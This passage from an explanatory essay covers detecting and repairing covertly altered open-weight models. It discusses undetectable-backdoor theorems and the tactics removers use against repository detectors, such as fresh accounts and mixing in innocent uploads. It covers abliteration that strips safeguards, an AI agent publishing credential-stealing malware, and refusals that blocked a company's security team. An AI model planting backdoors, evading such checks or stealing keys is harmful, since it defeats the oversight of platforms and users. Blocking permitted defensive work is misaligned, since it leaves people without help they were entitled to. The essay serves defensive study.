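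This theorem also fixes a weakness in the 2022 result for cosine networks. The tampering in that result is hard to detect, but the key gives its holder no special power because, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can find even more effective alterations than those it provides.

The practical evidence is still limited. Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on a network that represents small pictures of clothing as lists of numbers. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little. They left a precise estimate of the distance for future work.

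### How secure the assumptions are

Hardness assumptions can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published the proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the basis for many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly. Planted clique does not depend on that hypothesis, so the disproof doesn't make sparse PCA easy, but it is a reason to be cautious about unproved limits in general.

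Lattice problems have held up better. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes a quantum attack that an internal Claude model found against encryption based on highly structured lattices, which would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack by conventional computers, and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices, which are closest to those in the theorems. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but these do not affect the US standards for post-quantum encryption.

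If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the computational guarantee for cosine networks would lose its support. The limit of √(m/n) would still hold because it doesn't depend on computing power, but people without the key might be able to do what only the key holder can do now.

### What the theorems mean for safety removal

These theorems apply only to tampering that leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs essentially unchanged. They don't cover a model that openly complies with harmful requests, which is detectable by definition because sending it 20 prompts is an efficient test.

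The triggers in the theorems also make much simpler changes than a remover wants. In the 2022 paper they change a classification, and in the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues they produce nearly identical outputs for different inputs. A remover wants a language model to write detailed harmful answers on command. It might be possible to hide that too, but these proofs don't establish it.

The proofs also need a distribution of clean models for comparison. This makes sense when a customer buys a new model from a dishonest trainer, since the customer has no honest version to inspect. A remover who edits a published model is in a weaker position, because a platform with the original can see that something has changed. A theorem for this case would need a distribution of benign edits, which nobody knows for real language models. A platform can also reject a change that serves no stated purpose,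 even if it can't tell what the change does.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) does cover language models with white-box access. Its theorem assumes that honest developers obfuscate every model before release, using a cryptographic technique that makes a program's code reveal nothing useful beyond its behaviour. It also assumes that the attacker has a suitable method for hiding information in text. Developers do not release models in this form, and Bogdanov and colleagues judge the technique far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

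The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't cover ordinary language models either. Text satisfies the condition on inputs, but developers normally train the first layer instead of freezing it at random values, and they don't bound the distortion of later layers. So no published theorem of this kind covers the language models in use today. Whether hidden triggers in these models can be detected remains an open question, since the lack of a proof of undetectability doesn't provide a working test.

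### Checking one input at a time

It may be enough for a defender to check each input as it arrives and block any that activate a trigger, without deciding whether the model contains one. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is possible for functions that answer yes or no.

One way to model the problem is as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then replaces the function with another from the same class, which must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

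The defense works only if the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the original and altered functions play symmetrical roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on ε and on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. For rules of the form "yes if the number is above t", the dimension is 1. Some of these rules answer yes to 3 and others answer no, but none answers yes to 3 and no to 5. The best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to 50%, the error rate of guessing.

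The defence predicts what the function should output. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker has changed the output for one input in a million. The defender collects about 100,000 random inputs with the suspect function's outputs, and uses them to predict its output on a new input. The chance that this collection contains an altered output is at most 10%. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with fresh collections and takes the majority prediction, so an occasional altered output is unlikely to change the result. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output, the defender flags the input. The verdict is wrong at most a few per cent of the time.

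This guarantee is not achievable in practice for a large language model. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, so a model with eight billion weights would need billions of examples for each prediction. A remover can also choose the trigger, which violates the game's central condition.

Christiano and colleagues proved that some simpler classes can be defended efficiently, including any that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. When all inputs are equally likely, defending a decision tree of moderate size, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every circuit of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an efficient defence for real models would have to use some property that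 distinguishes those models from arbitrary programs.

### Repair without detection

A defender might repair a model without knowing whether it has a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to find them first.

The starting point is an older idea from computer science. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 7 + 60 = 67 and 5 − 60 = 45. The user then asks for 67 + 45, which gives 12. This can still work if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong, because the user avoids asking for that sum directly. Each attempt makes three requests, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers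 and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to models. If the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, a defender can repair the answer to one question by combining the model's answers to several random questions. For some functions with yes-or-no answers, including those that depend on only a few inputs, the defender can build an entire clean model. The repaired answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a trigger. The defender doesn't need the weights and can check the suspect model's overall accuracy directly.

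The other conditions all apply to the correct answers rather than the suspect model, so an attacker can't violate them by tampering more cleverly. But suitable answers to written requests are not known to resemble a linear function or a simple polynomial. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in the future.

Simpler repairs can fail. The 2022 paper proposed averaging a model's answers over slightly altered versions of an input, which neutralizes a trigger if it changes the input by less than a known amount. An attacker who knows that amount can use a larger change or corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training leaves it unchanged.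 A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would, however, notice that the training had no effect.

If someone altered an open-weight model after release, the most reliable repair is to restore the developer's signed original. This undoes open safety removal and eliminates any trigger the remover added, without having to detect either. It also discards useful fine-tuning, which someone would have to repeat from the original, and it can't remove a trigger that was already in the developer's release.

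## False alarms and pooled evidence in a model repository

A platform must decide which uploads to suspect before it can remove or repair altered models. Most uploads are innocent, so the number of false alarms depends mainly on how the detector treats benign edits. Hurtado's audit flagged about 11% of the 37 benign models in its held-out test. The rate on a real platform could differ considerably, because the uploads would not resemble those models. Even at 11%, most alarms could be false.

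### Innocent objects from an unfamiliar source

Some test images in the BOSS contest came from a camera that was not used for the training set, and the winning detector flagged almost 47% of that camera's innocent images. Steganalysts call this loss of accuracy cover-source mismatch. Cameras differ in their noise and processing, and a detector that looks for faint irregularities can mistake an unfamiliar camera's noise for a hidden message.

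A modest shift in the scores can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the scores of innocent images from familiar cameras form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of them. If innocent images from a new camera score 1.2 higher on average, the same threshold flags 47%.

A new model architecture could have the same effect on a weight detector. Hurtado's combined score is a sum of z-scores, so it depends on the population used for comparison. Assuming normally distributed scores, if the benign derivatives of a new architecture scored one standard deviation higher than those in the calibration set, a false positive rate of 11% would rise to 41%. If all scores were one standard deviation lower, the false positive rate would fall to about 1%, but the detection rate would fall from 90% to 61%. Hurtado acknowledges that the held-out tests do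 not guarantee the same accuracy on a genuinely new architecture. Unfamiliar benign edits to a familiar model could also shift the scores.

A platform could set a separate threshold for each model family, using benign derivatives of that family. But few benign derivatives exist in the first days after a release, and *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that abliterated versions of nearly every popular model appear within days. The platform could make its own fine-tunes and merges in advance, but these might not resemble the ones the public later makes.

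### Ninety true alarms among a thousand false ones

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 uploads and 1% of them are covertly stripped. Nobody knows the real share. With Hurtado's held-out rates, the audit would produce:

- 100 stripped models × 0.90 = 90 true alarms
- 9,900 other models × 0.11 = 1,089 false alarms

Only 90 of the 1,179 alarms, or 7.6%, would be true. In general, if a share π of uploads is stripped, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then:

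share of alarms that are true = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires f = dπ/(1 − π). Here that is 0.9 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.9%.

| Stripped share of 10,000 uploads | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | False positive rate needed for half to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 10% |
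| 1% | 90 | 1,089 | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,099 | 0.8% | 0.09% |

The false positive rate is uncertain. Hurtado's confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%, which would mean between 297 and 2,178 false alarms in the middle row.

A platform could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Hurtado chose thresholds that maximize the detection rate minus the false positive rate, a measure called Youden's index, which gives a percentage point of either rate the same weight. But in the example, a percentage point is one stripped model for the detection rate and 99 innocent models for the false positive rate. A platform should therefore set a higher threshold than Hurtado's, even though it would miss more stripped models. If the scores of both groups form bell curves of equal width, the threshold at which half the alarms are true would catch about 46 of the 100 stripped models and flag about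 46 innocent ones.

Reviewers could also send each flagged model 20 harmful prompts. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, with a threshold of ten harmful answers, this test would clear all but about two of the 1,089 false alarms and confirm nearly all the true ones. But a platform could instead send the prompts to every upload. It would then catch 99 or 100 of the stripped models with only about 17 false alarms, and would not need the audit to detect safety removal.

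The audit is more useful for models that pass the prompts because their unsafe behavior needs a trigger or because someone prepared them for the test. For these models, a refusal doesn't show that the alarm was false, so reviewers would have no quick way to clear the thousand models falsely flagged along with them.

### How many benign models a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.9%, which is low enough for half the alarms to be true, a platform would need to test it on about 330 benign models and have none flagged. If the true rate is f, the chance that the detector flags none of n benign models is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 0.9% and n is 330. If the detector flagged one model, the test would need about 520.

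Hurtado's test had 37 benign models. Even if the audit had flagged none of them, the result would have ruled out only false-alarm rates above about 8%. If one upload in 1,000 is stripped, a test would need about 3,300 benign models. These models would also need to resemble what people upload, or cover-source mismatch would make the measured rate misleading.

### Searching two million images

Steganalysts encountered both problems when they first searched the internet. After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in online images, *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) described a search of more than two million images from eBay auctions. Provos and Honeyman first calibrated their detector on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera and found no false positives. By the calculation above, this rules out false positive rates above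 about 0.2% for similar photographs.

On eBay, the detector flagged about 17,000 images, or nearly 1%. Provos and Honeyman judged that most of these were false positives. The calibration photographs came straight from the camera, while many of the eBay images were low quality. Drawings and paintings with plain backgrounds also triggered the detector.

To check the alarms, Provos and Honeyman used about 60 computers to guess the passwords that would reveal hidden messages. Most of the alarms were for JPHide, a program that stores extra data that makes a correct guess recognizable. The system found the passwords for test images they had inserted with known passwords, but it found no genuine message in any of the 15,000 images flagged for JPHide.

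A hider with a strong password would have escaped this check. But Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were easy to guess. At that rate, if 11 of the 15,000 images had contained real messages, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 96%. The detector also missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages in tests, so the search is good evidence that such messages were rare on eBay, but it doesn't rule them out. LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* describes a follow-up that examined a million images from internet discussion groups and flagged about 20,000, roughly twice the rate on eBay.

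Searching a whole platform is much easier when the target has an unmistakable signature. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. In the largest campaign, someone had attached a Windows program to the end of the weight files of two "uncensored" models. An honest publisher has no obvious reason to do that, so the finding needed little statistical interpretation. In a scan of that size, a detector with an 11% false positive rate would flag about 360,000 innocent repositories, and one with a 0.9% rate would still flag more than 29,000.

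### Combining evidence from several uploads

A platform can make better use of a detector by combining its scores for several uploads from the same account. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2007), Ker considers investigators who seize a computer containing thousands of pictures. If they test each picture separately, they will get many alarms even when the owner is innocent. Pooled detection instead combines the scores to judge the whole collection.

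Suppose that intact models have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and stripped models have a mean of d with the same spread. If an account uploads m stripped models with independent scores, the total averages md. Its standard deviation is only √m, because random variations partly cancel. The distance from an innocent account, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

md / √m = d√m

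The table shows the per-account false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 90% of accounts that upload only stripped models. The stronger detector has d = 2.5, which matches Hurtado's held-out rates if the scores are normally distributed. The weaker one has d = 0.5.

| Uploads combined | Stronger detector | Weaker detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 61% |
| 25 | negligible | 11% |
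| 100 | negligible | 0.01% |

The weaker detector is as accurate with 25 uploads as the stronger one is with a single upload. Combining scores across uploads could therefore help against a remover who has reduced the trace in each model without eliminating it.

The same arithmetic gives the square root law for a message spread over many covers. A hider with 100 times as many images must put a tenth as much in each to keep the risk of detection constant. Ker's experiments with 14,000 photographs fit this pattern. Detection was poor with ten images filled to an average of 1% of their capacity, with 100 images at 0.3%, and with 1,000 images at 0.1%. At each of these payloads, reliability rose rapidly once the warden had more images.

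A remover can't spread safety removal thinly over many models, because each stripped model has to comply with harmful requests. But the remover can upload innocent models alongside the stripped ones. If only k of the m uploads are stripped, the distance falls to kd/√m. With one stripped model among 25 uploads, it is d/5, so adding up the scores works much worse than testing that model alone. A platform would need to look for unusually high individual scores as well as a high total. Ker likewise found that the hider's best strategy depends on how the warden combines the scores. If the warden only counts how many scores are positive, the hider should concentrate the message in a few images.

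### When more evidence misleads

Ker's calculations also depend on how often a detector makes large errors. For one common image detector, extreme scores were so frequent that the usual √m rule did not apply to the average score. Based on the curve Ker fitted to this detector's errors, averaging the scores of 100 images would provide about 5.7 times as much evidence as one image, instead of ten times.

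A small constant error causes more trouble. Ker found that on some kinds of photographs the detector overestimated the hidden message by 0.5% of the image's capacity or more. Such an error looks like a small message in every image, so combining many images "floods" the warden with false alarms. Training the detector on the right kind of image removes the problem, but the warden may not know which kind that is.

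A model platform that pools evidence across uploads could falsely accuse a publisher who specializes in an unusual kind of merge. Suppose the publisher's harmless models score 0.3 standard deviations above average. This hardly matters for one upload, but the total for 100 independent uploads would be three standard deviations above average. The platform would become more confident in the false accusation as it collected more evidence.

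Uploads from one account are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a publisher often uses the same original model and training procedure. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.25, no number of uploads can provide more evidence than four independent ones. Compressed copies of the same model may add almost nothing, so a platform should count them as one upload.

### Finding the account that stands out

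A platform can compare its users with each other instead of setting a fixed standard for innocence. *Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) describes the task as finding the guilty users among many.

Suppose that 4,000 users send 200 images each and a detector has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 8,000 innocent images, or two per user on average. If it detects only 5% of one guilty user's images, that user will trigger about ten alarms. An innocent user has less than a one in 20,000 chance of reaching ten, so probably no innocent user will. This calculation assumes that the detector has the same false positive rate for every innocent user, which cover-source mismatch makes unlikely.

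Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, tested a version of this approach on images from a social networking site, with up to 4,000 users and up to 200 images from each. They used the local outlier factor to measure how unusual each user was. This is roughly the ratio of a user's distance from the most similar users to those users' distances from their own nearest neighbours. If a user is 6 units from the nearest neighbours, and those neighbours are 2 units from their own, the factor is about 3. A typical user has a factor close to 1.

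The method could pick out, from thousands of users, a guilty one who sent moderate amounts of hidden data. This is encouraging for a platform because the images came from real users, who had taken and processed them in different ways. In *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (2014), Ker and Pevný note that laboratory tests usually avoid the difficulties caused by such differences and by the warden not knowing the hiding settings.

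However, an innocent researcher who publishes experimental models could stand out more than someone who covertly removes a model's safeguards. And if many accounts use the same removal tool, their models may be so similar that none is an outlier. The ranking is therefore better for deciding whom to review first than whom to ban.

### What new accounts do to the evidence

All these methods need several uploads from the same person. A remover who opens a new account for every model keeps m at 1, so the evidence never accumulates. If someone spreads 100 stripped models over 25 accounts, each account gives a distance of only 2d, compared with 10d if all 100 were on one account.

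Uploaders can change their account names quickly. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that used a fresh account to publish a fake model containing software that steals passwords and keys. Five hours later, the agent used the same account under a new name to publish another malicious upload, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Security researchers connected the two names, and the platform disabled all 13 repositories the same day. A platform that tracks accounts by a permanent identifier can keep pooling evidence after a name change, but it needs some other way to link separate accounts.

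The platform could also group uploads by similar weight differences, or display models from new accounts less prominently. Grouping would catch repeated use of one edit, but could also link strangers who used the same public tool. With less prominent display, fewer people would find a model with covertly removed safeguards before the platform had much evidence about its publisher, but honest newcomers' models would also be harder to find.

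### What an alarm can achieve

If only 7.6% of alarms are true, an alarm alone justifies little more than the review that Hurtado recommends. Once reviewers confirm that a model was covertly stripped of its safeguards, the platform can remove it, correct its description or restrict access to it. The appropriate response depends on how the platform treats models whose publishers disclose that they removed the safeguards.

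Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a report published in Transformer. The platform's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. But, as Stokel-Walker points out, a model whose safeguards have been removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes.

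Enforcement has been uneven. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other stripped models from the same publisher stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 version that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the publisher's own tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other publishers that advertised offensive hacking also stayed up, so the name doesn't fully explain the removal. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about it.

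If a platform allows models whose safeguards have been openly removed, exposing a covert removal may lead only to a corrected label. The new label protects people who would have used the model believing its safeguards were intact. It does little to stop someone who wants an unrestricted model, because they can search for one.

### The dispute over hosting stripped models

Critics of hosting these models mainly worry about how easily people can get them. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from mass distribution. Stokel-Walker also cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in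 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safeguards.

Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits do not outweigh the risks and that publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Her view appears in 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language article on the Transformer report.

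Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, says abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to 何, Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and Woodward agrees that unrestricted models can help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

Hugging Face's experience gives this argument some support. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent attacked the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company as describing "tens of thousands of automated actions". The technology news site The Stack reports that leading American models blocked the company's security team because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. This is good evidence that refusals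 can obstruct legitimate work. But the reports don't describe that copy of GLM 5.2 as stripped of its safeguards, so the case supports access to open-weight models more directly than it supports hosting versions without them.

Andrew Arditi, whose research with colleagues provided the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". He favours research into ways for users to customize a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. Allowing such customization would make detection harder, because a detector would have to distinguish permitted reductions in refusal from forbidden ones.

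### Copies outside the platform

Users had downloaded the five malicious models in Faisal's report 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on another platform, Ollama. Stripped models can have far more downloads. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined 11,598 models it classed as uncensored and found 25 with more than a million downloads each. These counts may include repeated downloads by the same person, but many people still have copies that no platform can recall.

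A person can also download an intact model, remove its safeguards and never upload the result, which leaves a platform's detector with nothing to examine.

### Training models to resist removal

Before releasing a model, developers can try to protect private copies by making its safeguards harder to remove. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested SEAM and TAR, two existing defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, abliteration produced harmful answers to 85% of the requests in one test set with no added defence, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit succeeded, so they overstate what a single edit would achieve. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47%.

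Kuo and colleagues then introduced abliteration-resistant tuning, which trains a model to remain safe after a simulated abliteration. They summarize the reduction in attack success as 10–20%, but the effect varied widely. Used alone on a small Gemma model, the training cut the success of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding it to SEAM or TAR on Gemma cut abliteration's success by 16 to 21 percentage points. On the larger Llama model, abliteration's success fell from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning worked as well as before. None of the defences reduced harmful answers to the level of an unattacked model.

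Russinovich's Fool's Gold instead assumes that someone will remove the refusals, and trains the model to give convincing but incorrect answers to dangerous requests once that happens. In seven of the eight models tested, 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests after removal contained an error that would make the procedure fail. A user who can't tell which answers are wrong has less reason to rely on any of them. But someone who combines many answers can sometimes recover the correct procedure. With 64 answers per request, this worked for 8.3% of the requests on one Qwen model and for considerably more on some others. Russinovich cautions that safe deployment would require better control over the false answers.

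These defences could limit what people do with private copies, which a repository scan cannot. But they have to be in place before release. Fool's Gold gives no protection if an undefended version of the same model is already public, since anyone can remove the safeguards from that version instead.
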